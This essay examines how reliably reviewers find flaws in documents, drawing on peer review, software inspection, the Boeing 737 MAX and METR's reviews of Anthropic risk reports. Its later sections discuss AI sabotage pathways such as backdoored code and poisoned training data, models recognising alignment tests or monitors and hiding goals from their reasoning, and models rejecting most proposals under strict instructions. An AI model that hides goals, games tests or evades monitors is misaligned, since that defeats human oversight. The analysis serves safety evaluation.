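Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor who reviewed the paper with eight weaknesses, thinks such experiments underestimate reviewers. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more, but the editors never asked her to. Many reviewers probably stop at that point too, since three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper.

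But reviewers stopping after one fatal flaw can't explain the whole result. In the 2008 analysis, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomization was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers who thought a paper was publishable had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors.

Reviewers may do even worse with missing information, because they have to know what a complete report contains to notice that something is absent. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials.

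### Several teams, one document

Software engineers have tested whether more readers find more flaws in requirements documents, which describe what a program should do before anyone writes it. Readers of these documents, like readers of a safety file, have to find problems in a system they can't try.

In *N-Fold inspection* (1990), Johnny Martin and W. T. Tsai proposed having several small teams inspect the same document separately, with a moderator then merging their lists of faults. They tested the idea on a 22-page description of a railroad control system with 99 planted faults. Harel and Kantorowitz report in *Estimating the Number of Faults Remaining in Software Code Documents* that two teams found 1.5 times as many faults as one, and that no fault was on every team's list.

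*An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) repeated the experiment with nine teams. *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* (Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi) reports the results of that repeat and adds several new experiments on much shorter documents about a costume shop and a missile launcher. Every team had three students.

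| Document and readers | Teams | Found by one team | Found by all teams together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad, final-year students | 9 | 35% | 78% |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 7 | 39% | 83% |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 8 | 36% | 76% |
| Costume shop, students with one year's study | 8 | 23% | 62% |
| Missile launcher, students with one year's study | 7 | 20% | 59% |

Expertise made a large difference. The researchers' model implies that three final-year teams would find about as many faults as seven or eight beginner teams. But teams given 40 minutes with the two-page costume shop document did about as well as teams given 20.

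Adding teams helped less than it would have if the teams had found faults independently. Nine teams together found 78% of the faults. If each team had an independent 35% chance of finding each fault, together they would have found 98%, according to *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025), which attributes the difference to the students' nearly identical training.

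Differences in how hard faults are to find could produce the same shortfall. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of finding each easy fault and a 10% chance of finding each hard one, and half the faults are hard. An average team still finds 35%. Nine teams would find nearly all the easy faults but only 61% of the hard ones, or 81% overall. Shared training may partly explain why some faults are hard for everyone.

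The 2025 paper also tests a remedy. Twenty-three engineering students looked for naturally occurring defects in software requirements, using two methods. One was a checklist, and the other was to build a working model of the software, which a tool then ran through many scenarios. The researchers then combined individuals' results to form imaginary teams of four. In the longest documents, teams using only checklists missed about 37% of the defects, teams using only models missed 14%, and teams with two people using each method missed 7%.

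Mixing computer science and electrical engineering students made no clear difference. But their backgrounds are much more alike than a statistician's and an accident investigator's, and all the students had the same training for the task. Still, an organizer who has assembled a varied panel should also give its members different ways of reading the file. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers reused the same 23 people in many imaginary teams and had to estimate the total number of defects.

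Research on professional programmers suggests that adding reviewers may not be enough to find more errors. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections of real code at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers, and one or two separate inspections. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of inspections significantly changed how many defects were found.

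That is surprising, because the reviewers often found completely different defects, so adding reviewers should have raised the total. Perhaps people read less carefully when they know others are reading too. The test was also noisy, because nobody knew how many defects each piece of code contained and Porter and colleagues had to compare the number found per thousand lines. The planted-fault experiments measure detection more precisely, but their participants were students who knew there were faults to find.

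### What more reviewers can and can't find

Suppose each reviewer finds 30% of the flaws in a safety file, about the rate in the BMJ's tests. If reviewers miss flaws independently, the chance that three of them all miss a particular flaw is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34. Together they would find about 66%. The general formula is:

Share of flaws found = v × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Here *n* is the number of reviewers, *p* is the chance that one reviewer notices a flaw that the file reveals, and *v* is the share of flaws that the file reveals. If a fifth of flaws leave no trace in the documents, *v* is 0.8, and the panel can't find more than 80% of them no matter how many reviewers it has.

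The table shows the effect of adding reviewers under three assumptions. When flaws differ in difficulty, each reviewer finds half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, which still averages 30%.

| Reviewers | All flaws equally hard | Half easy, half hard | Half easy, half hard, and a fifth leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 46% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 55% |
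| 10 | 97% | 83% | 66% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 94% | 75% |

Under the last assumption, doubling a panel from 10 to 20 reviewers raises the share of problems it finds from 66% to 75%. If the developer instead revealed half of what the file leaves out, the original 10 reviewers would find 74%, and this would probably cost much less.

An expert can notice some omissions from the documents alone. Kantorowitz and colleagues deliberately left out functions, such as a way to update the inventory in an inventory system, which a reader who knows about inventories can spot. Other flaws can't be found by reading the documents, however carefully. The French company PIP, for example, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while its documents described an approved medical gel.

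Reviewers can miss flaws even when a document is complete. Harel and Kantorowitz followed five important pieces of software that a programmer and a team leader reviewed three to five times each, fixing faults as they went. The first round of reviews found 65 faults and later rounds found 39. Testers and customers then found another 25. These reviewers could read every line of the software, whereas reviewers of a safety file see only a description of the AI system.

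### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the plane was safe and what training its pilots needed. The plane's large engines tended to push its nose up in some steep maneuvers, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and only after two separate signs of trouble. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

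In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed one of the two conditions, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single sensor on the plane's nose could now set off MCAS again and again.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the documents Boeing did submit contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The relevant information was scattered across so many documents that reviewers had trouble seeing how the parts fitted together.

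The FAA's training staff had the worst information. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, on the grounds that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. That November, he noticed in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The FAA's 2017 training report still didn't mention MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

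Boeing also didn't share an important test result with the FAA. It assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said that Boeing's simulator tests had also left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, even though these alarms could distract the crew.

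Two MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from one sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS.

Better readers might have helped by questioning the four-second assumption, although it was consistent with FAA guidance, and by asking what would happen if the sensor failed. But ten more engineers reading about the original MCAS could not have discovered that Boeing had changed it. The FAA's training staff needed a short notice of the change, which either Boeing or the FAA's own flight test staff could have sent.

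### Fictitious implants

For a 2012 investigation, reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* tested European medical device assessors, known as notified bodies, by posing as representatives of a manufacturer seeking approval for a new artificial hip. They modeled the invented hip on a metal one that its maker recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. The file they submitted indicated that the hip could release harmful amounts of metal into the body. One notified body still told the reporters it was prepared to approve the hip.

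The Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten made up a mesh implant for women with pelvic organ prolapse, using a piece of the netting that mandarin oranges are sold in. She sent a file on it to three notified bodies, and all of them responded favorably, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' 2018 Implant Files investigation.

The two cases show that assessors can fail to act on a serious warning in front of them. The hip's danger was documented in its file, and the assessors might have recognized the netting in the mesh if they had insisted on examining a sample. These tests don't show how often assessors make such mistakes, since the journalists approached only some of Europe's notified bodies and neither device completed the approval process. The EU has also tightened its rules on medical devices since then.

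An AI review body should record which flaws its reviewers noticed as well as what it decided. If it clears a dangerous system even though three reviewers reported the problem, training reviewers to find flaws better won't prevent that mistake.

### Checking a safety file

Reviewers should start by tracing each important safety claim back to its original evidence. In this invented example, a developer wants to let a model run code with little supervision:

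| Claim | Evidence the developer cites | What a reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts | It caught 190 of 200 test attacks | The test log contains 260 attacks, and nobody explains why 60 are missing from the total |
| Staff respond to every warning within ten minutes | A written policy | No records of how long staff actually took |
| The model cannot contact outside servers | A security test in March | The developer gave the model a web browser in May |

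If the monitor missed all 60 of the omitted attacks, it caught only 73%. The developer may have had a good reason to leave them out, but it should have to give one. Tracing claims takes time, so reviewers should begin with those that would change the verdict if false. They should also recount a sample of the simpler figures, since even a careful developer can make clerical mistakes, like the miscounted survey response METR found when reviewing an Anthropic report.

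Tracing claims won't reveal dangers that the file omits, so each reviewer should list what the file ought to contain before opening it. A good list is harder to write after reading the file, because the developer's account makes some questions seem natural and others irrelevant. For a monitor, the list might include its failure rate on attacks written by outsiders, what happens when it is switched off, and how long staff take to respond to a warning. Reviewers then mark each item as present, absent or withheld, and ask the developer about everything missing.

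Reviewers should also use different methods from one another. Two could trace claims back to the evidence, while two others imagine that the model has sabotaged the company and work backward to what must have gone wrong. All of them should keep reading after finding a fatal flaw, because the developer may fix it and resubmit the file.

The developer should report any change that affects what the model can do, what tools it has, who uses it, or when a safeguard acts. The notice should go to every reviewer, because a change that looks small to one specialist may matter a great deal to another, as the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would have mattered to the FAA's training staff. It should list the conclusions that relied on the old design, and someone on the review body should then decide which parts of the review to repeat.

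When two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. If one reviewer finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4, or 30. The two have found 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain. The estimate is often too low, because both reviewers tend to find the easy flaws, and it excludes flaws that leave no trace in the file. Porter and colleagues decided against the method because their reviewers' lists often had nothing in common.

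### Practice files with planted flaws

A review body can directly measure how well its reviewers find flaws by planting some in practice files. Harel and Kantorowitz suggest testing inspectors this way beforehand, and *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* recommends test manuscripts for journal reviewers.

The organizer could take an old safety file and add about 20 flaws of different kinds, such as totals that don't match the test log, conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and the omission of tests that an expert should expect. The flaws should resemble developers' real mistakes, because a panel that finds 60% of unrealistic flaws may find a much smaller share of real ones. The organizer should tell reviewers that the file is for practice and ask them to list every flaw they can find, which avoids Greenhalgh's problem. Reviewers should also review a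 file with no planted flaws, because otherwise someone who objects to every paragraph would get an excellent score.

Suppose five reviewers find an average of 6 of the 20 flaws each, and 12 different flaws between them. If they had missed flaws independently, they would have found about 17 together. The gap suggests they overlook the same things, so the organizer should look at the 8 flaws everyone missed. If most of those concern security, the panel needs a security engineer. The test is too short to rank the reviewers precisely, because someone who finds 6 of 20 flaws could have a true detection rate from about 12% to 54%.

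The result also helps a regulator interpret a review that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a file has one serious flaw, and the panel would find 60% of such flaws. The chance that there is a flaw and the panel misses it is 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.12, and the chance that there is no flaw is 0.70. If the panel finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw is therefore 0.12 / 0.82, or about 15%. If a fifth of serious flaws leave no trace in real files, the panel would find only 48% of all serious flaws, and the remaining chance would be about 18%.

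## Judging whether a new design will work

A design can look free of errors on paper and still fail when someone builds it. Funders therefore need reviewers who can predict which designs will work, usually from a written description alone. Researchers have tested such predictions for inventions, start-ups and, more recently, AI research ideas.

### Inventions

The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, reviewed more than 13,000 ideas for new products between 1976 and 2000. Its method was close to document review. An inventor paid a fee, about US$185 in 1995, and sent in a description of the idea and any sketches, patent applications or test reports. An analyst, usually an engineer, spent five to seven hours on it and avoided further contact with the inventor. The analyst rated 37 characteristics, such as likely profit and the risk of development problems, then used judgment to choose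 an overall grade. Colleagues discussed the grade at a meeting before it became final.

*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared these grades with telephone surveys in which inventors said whether they had ever sold the product.

| Grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
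|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: promising, but needs more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go ahead, modest returns likely | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
| All ideas | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

In the earlier period, the grades separated good ideas from bad ones very well, with an area under the curve of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the NIH's scores. This comparison slightly favors the analysts, because the NIH figure covers only proposals good enough to fund, while Åstebro and Koehler could follow up ideas of every grade. Among ideas that reached the market, those with higher grades also had higher returns. The median return was 26% for grades A and B, −13% for C and −29% for D.

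If grades A to C count as predictions of success, the analysts were right about 78.9% of the earlier ideas. Predicting failure every time would have been right 89.3% of the time, but it would have missed all 60 successful inventions, and the analysts found 45 of them. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. If only one AI system in a hundred were dangerous, a reviewer who cleared all of them would be 99% accurate but would miss every dangerous system.

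The analysts gave favorable grades to 148 of the earlier ideas, and 103 of these never reached the market. Åstebro and Koehler conclude that the analysts were too optimistic, much as domain experts were about grant proposals in Denmark. They think the analysts focused on the details of each idea and paid too little attention to how rarely ideas succeed. That is plausible, but the analysts never stated probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler inferred them from a formula that predicts whether an analyst would give a favorable grade, but an analyst can sensibly recommend an idea with only a 30% chance of success.

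The grades were less informative in later years. From 1989 to 1993, ideas graded A to C were about eight times as likely to reach the market as ideas graded D or E. From 1994 to 2001, they were less than three times as likely.

A formula can go out of date, just as an analyst's judgment can. One that used only four of the characteristics got 80.5% of the earlier ideas right, slightly more than the analysts did. On the later ideas it got only 66.2% right, while the analysts got 81.1%. A simpler method may last better. Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics*, counted each idea's good and bad characteristics separately and correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes in a later period, though here too, always predicting failure would probably have been right more often. Their method also reproduced 91.8% of the experts' correct forecasts, so much of what looks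 like expert intuition may be close to counting good and bad characteristics.

Bad grades could have made some inventors give up, which would make the analysts look better than they were. Åstebro and Koehler cite an estimate of this effect that is too small to explain the results.

### Start-ups

Experts had much less to read at the Venture Mentoring Service of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which helps people at the university start businesses. In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020) studied how 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives evaluated 537 ventures there. The experts read a short summary of each venture and didn't meet its founders. The founders were never told the evaluations, so a bad one couldn't discourage them.

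The experts could tell good ventures from bad ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, websites and apps, or business software.

*Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (2015), an earlier draft covering 652 ventures, gives the size of the effect. It measured experts' opinion of a venture by how many of them volunteered to mentor it. About 22% of ventures eventually had regular sales, but the chance was about 26% for a venture that attracted one standard deviation more volunteers than average. The experts' opinion therefore had some predictive value, but not enough to justify a large bet on a single venture. Among ventures that had already won money from professional investors, the number of volunteers no longer predicted success, perhaps because this group varied less (range restriction).

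Specialists did not seem to predict better. In the research-intensive fields, ventures did better when people from other industries volunteered, but interest from people who had spent most of their careers in the venture's own industry did not predict how well it did. However, only about 30 specialists read each summary, compared with 110 other people, so the specialists' average was noisier. When the researchers counted anyone with some experience in the industry as a specialist, the groups were nearly equal in size and the difference was no longer clear. Volunteering also may not reflect a specialist's opinion of a venture, since a specialist might volunteer for a weak one because it needs help.

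Scott and colleagues suggest that software ventures are harder to judge because they change more. A company built on a patent or a laboratory result usually keeps its original idea, but a software company can cheaply try one product after another. By the time it succeeds or fails, its business may no longer match the summary. AI designs are probably more like software in this respect. A funder should ask which parts of a design the developer is committed to and give less weight to reviewers' opinions of the rest.

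Professional investors also make many mistakes. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) examined more than 8,000 deals that one venture capital firm considered. Start-ups that the firm backed did better than those it scored and turned down, which did better than those it never scored. Yet only 32% of the start-ups it backed went on to raise more than $10 million in venture capital, and only 13% raised more than $25 million. Even these figures may overstate how well the firm chose, because its backing could itself have attracted other investors.

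### AI research ideas with known results

Start-ups take years to succeed or fail, but a single paper often compares two AI methods. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test from such comparisons. They described two competing ideas from the same paper, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules, without giving the results. The task was to predict which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

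Twenty-five researchers took part, five for each of five topics in language AI, including reasoning and alignment. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. The researchers judged 45 pairs of ideas in all and spent about nine minutes on each judgment.

| Prediction by | Pairs right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% |
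| AI system trained on earlier results | 29 of 45 | 64.4% |

The majority vote was no better than tossing a coin. The 60.0% scored by the best expert on each topic is not evidence of skill either, because Wen and colleagues picked those experts after seeing the answers. If five people each answer nine questions by tossing a coin, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average.

With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and the AI system got only seven more pairs right than they did. The outcomes came from published papers, whose authors usually wanted their own idea to win. Still, if choosing between ideas on paper were easy, people who had published on these topics should have done better.

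The experts agreed with one another more than their accuracy would suggest. On average, each expert sided with the majority on 75.1% of the pairs, but each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people tossing coins would side with it 69% of the time. The 75.1% figure implies that any two experts gave the same answer on between 55% and 63% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The experts apparently shared some ideas about what makes a method good, but these ideas didn't help them pick the better one.

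One of those ideas may have been that sophisticated mathematics is a good sign. Wen and colleagues found that people often chose the more mathematically complex method even in pairs where it had done worse. An organizer who measured only agreement could not have discovered that the majority vote was worthless.

Written descriptions do seem to contain clues that the experts missed. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and had it search for related papers. On all 1,585 pairs in the test, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for the same model without the training. (The 52% is better than it looks. If a model changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places, Wen and colleagues counted it as wrong, so random answers would have scored 25%.)

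The trained system learned from the outcomes of thousands of similar ideas, an advantage few reviewers get. An AI review body won't have that many outcomes to learn from for a long time. A system trained on benchmark results might also be useless for predicting whether a safety method will work against a model that is trying to defeat it.

A proposal can also read better than it works. In an experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas by human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, each spending more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores fell further for the AI-generated ideas than for the human ones, and the AI ideas lost their advantage, as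 Kanke (2026) notes in *RTASTE*. The later scores were still opinions, but they came from reviewers who could see the results of trying the idea.

### Whether safety researchers agree

Many AI safety research proposals have no benchmark that could show whether they succeeded. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore examines how often experienced safety researchers at least agree on which proposal is better.

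Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. A Claude model had written 135 research proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then scored again. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

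| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| 92 selected comparisons | 77% |

Discussion alone did not help. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% only for preferences in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. There were just 65 of these, fewer than one in five, so the rise could easily be chance.

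Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and by adding comparisons between proposals on different questions. This is a sensible way to build a test with clear answers, but leaving out the close calls makes researchers seem to agree more than they do about ordinary proposals. Range restriction has the opposite effect. A funder must also judge the close calls, which are usually the ones it needs help with.

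All of these figures measure agreement with experts. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so the researchers could have agreed and still been wrong, like the experts in Wen and colleagues' test.

The researchers had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and then about four minutes per proposal for discussion. Recordings of the discussions suggest that lack of time contributed to some of their disagreements. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time should reduce both problems. It would probably help less with the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques behave, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. The Canadian analysts had five to seven hours for each invention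 and did much better, although they were judging a different kind of idea. It would be worth giving safety researchers the same amount of time before concluding that they can't judge proposals.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could read many more proposals than people can, at much lower cost. The first tests suggest they are not yet good enough to decide alone.

On the 92 selected comparisons, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Comparing this with the researchers' 77% is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. Each proposal answered a particular question, and the models gave too much weight to how well it answered, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose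 by 17 percentage points, but they could test this on only 18 pairs.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Luck can move a score on 92 pairs by about ten points in either direction, so it is hard to tell from this test which models judge proposals better.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize weak research plans. The researchers reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, leaving out the results, and classed each as sound or weak by the conference reviewers' soundness scores. With ordinary instructions, twelve models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 19.9%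 of the weak proposals but only 36.2% of the sound ones.

Under strict instructions, the models rejected more proposals but were no better at telling sound ones from weak ones. On average, their approval rate was 18 percentage points higher for sound proposals than for weak ones with ordinary instructions, and 16 points higher with strict ones. Individual models differed widely. Under strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 72% of the weak ones and approved 66% of the sound ones. A review body that wants to use a model should therefore test the exact model and instructions on proposals whose quality it already knows.

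The labels in this test are also opinions, and the conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their view of the methods. Ho and colleagues partly addressed this by having machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

Kanke tested models' predictions against real outcomes. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language AI and proposed five small follow-up experiments for each paper. The models worked both alone and in teams, and produced 415 proposals. Before any experiments were run, the models stated the probability that each result would pass a threshold they had chosen, then ranked each set of five by how worthwhile the experiments were. A separate AI agent attempted all of them, including those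 ranked last, so the test avoided the problem of missing outcomes in grant review.

The models' forecasts were better than always predicting the average success rate. But they were not measurably better than forecasts by a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five plans, so the extra reading and searching didn't noticeably help. A model's top-ranked experiment was more likely than a random pick to be the one that three AI auditors valued most, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first.

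The experiment also exposed a problem with letting forecasters set their own thresholds. Four of the proposals for one paper tested the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three of these proposals had required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required eight and failed. A review body that asks developers or reviewers for predictions should set the threshold itself, or those who choose easy targets will appear to have the best judgment.

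Models do much better when they can learn as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model proposed an experiment, another AI system ran it and reported the result, and the model decided what to try next. Human experts worked under the same rules. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The tasks gave quick, clear feedback, which many safety questions don't. Opus 5.5 was also among the models whose advance rankings were of little use in Kanke's experiment, so skill at learning from results evidently doesn't make a model good at choosing without them.

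### Combining review with trials

Trials cost more than document reviews, so a funder with many proposals will probably want to use both. Suppose it receives 200 designs, of which 20 would work. Its reviewers do as well as the Canadian analysts did in their better years, recommending 75% of the designs that would work and 21% of those that wouldn't. A small trial passes 80% of the designs that would work and 10% of the others.

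| Method | Trials needed | Designs backed | Backed designs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| Trial of every design | 200 | 34 | 16 |
| Review, then trial of recommended designs | 53 | 16 | 12 |
| Random choice of 53 designs, then trial | 53 | 9 | 4 |

Review followed by trials needs about a quarter as many trials as testing everything, and three-quarters of the designs the funder backs will work. But it misses four good designs that testing everything would have found. If the reviewers are no better than chance, as the AI experts appeared to be, the last row of the table applies and the funder has wasted its money on reviewing. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' errors are unrelated to errors in the trials. If a design does well in small trials for the same superficial reason that it impresses reviewers, fewer of the backed designs will work.

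The trial should test whatever the reviewers disagree about most. Suppose a developer wants three years of funding for a new way to catch a model's sabotage attempts, and the reviewers disagree on whether it will work on unfamiliar attacks. The funder could pay a separate team for two weeks to write 50 new attacks and count how many the method catches. Before the test, the reviewers should state how many they expect it to catch, and the funder should decide how many would be enough. The test would cost little compared with three years of funding.

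A small trial can still mislead, because a method that catches a weak model may fail against a stronger one that recognizes the monitor. If the design might be dangerous, the trial could also cause harm, so reviewers have to judge from the documents whether it is safe to run. That is a narrower question than whether the whole design will work.

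## Reviewing an AI developer's risk report

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews are the closest thing to a track record for document review in AI. In each one, METR said whether it agreed with Anthropic's rating of a risk and how well Anthropic had supported that rating.

| Published | Risk | Models | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the evidence |
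|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Sabotage | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, not negligible | Agreed | Good enough, with some weak arguments |
| March 12, 2026 | Sabotage | Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | Agreed | Several weak supporting claims |
| May 8, 2026 | Automated research | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Very low | Agreed | Inadequate |
| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | Agreed | Questioned the method |
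| November 5, 2026 | Automated research | Models as of July 15 | Low | Agreed | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR accepted Anthropic's rating all five times. It may well have been right, but these agreements can't show whether METR would notice if Anthropic rated a dangerous system too low. Practice files with planted flaws could test that.

People outside Anthropic could already use nearly all of these models when the reviews appeared, with the internal Model 2 as the main exception. So METR usually had some idea of how a model had behaved in public, which no reviewer can know before a release.

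### October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. They also went through nine pathways to harm, such as planting backdoors in code or corrupting the training data of future models.

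Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of the company's limits for autonomy. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability and that it knew of nothing else essential to the assessment.

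METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account didn't differ substantially from the company's.

The checklist did expose a mistake. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have caught this by reading the draft more carefully, because Anthropic itself didn't know.

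METR graded 16 of the report's claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, but it still had three significant objections:

- The model might have harmful goals that it never mentioned in its reasoning.
- It might recognize Anthropic's alignment tests and behave better during them.
- For several pathways, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the harmful actions involved.

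METR didn't think any of these changed the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much harm, a reason that applies less to more capable models.

Anthropic improved the report substantially during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, a few of them new. The improvement is good for safety but makes the review harder to interpret, because METR was grading an argument it had helped to improve.

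### March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6

METR changed its practice when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote the report in February and had a revised version ready by March 3. METR reviewed both but told readers to rely on its review of the original, the version that shows how well Anthropic argues without help.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again supplied the redacted passages and a draft internal review, and it answered METR's questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

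METR's main doubt was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to show whether the model behaves as intended. The model may have recognized some of the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new ability emerging. A regulator deciding in January whether to allow the release would not have had that evidence.

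### May 2026: a conclusion without adequate evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR had seen non-public material for this review too, but its most serious criticisms were about evidence in the report itself.

Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, for several reasons. The numbers in the explanations below are invented.

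The sample of 15 researchers was too small. If one researcher in ten believed that the model could do a colleague's job, a random sample of that size would have a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of including no one who believed it.

**The answer choices were too coarse.** If people can only answer yes or no, someone who thinks the model can do 60% of a researcher's job gives the same answer as someone who thinks it can do 5%.

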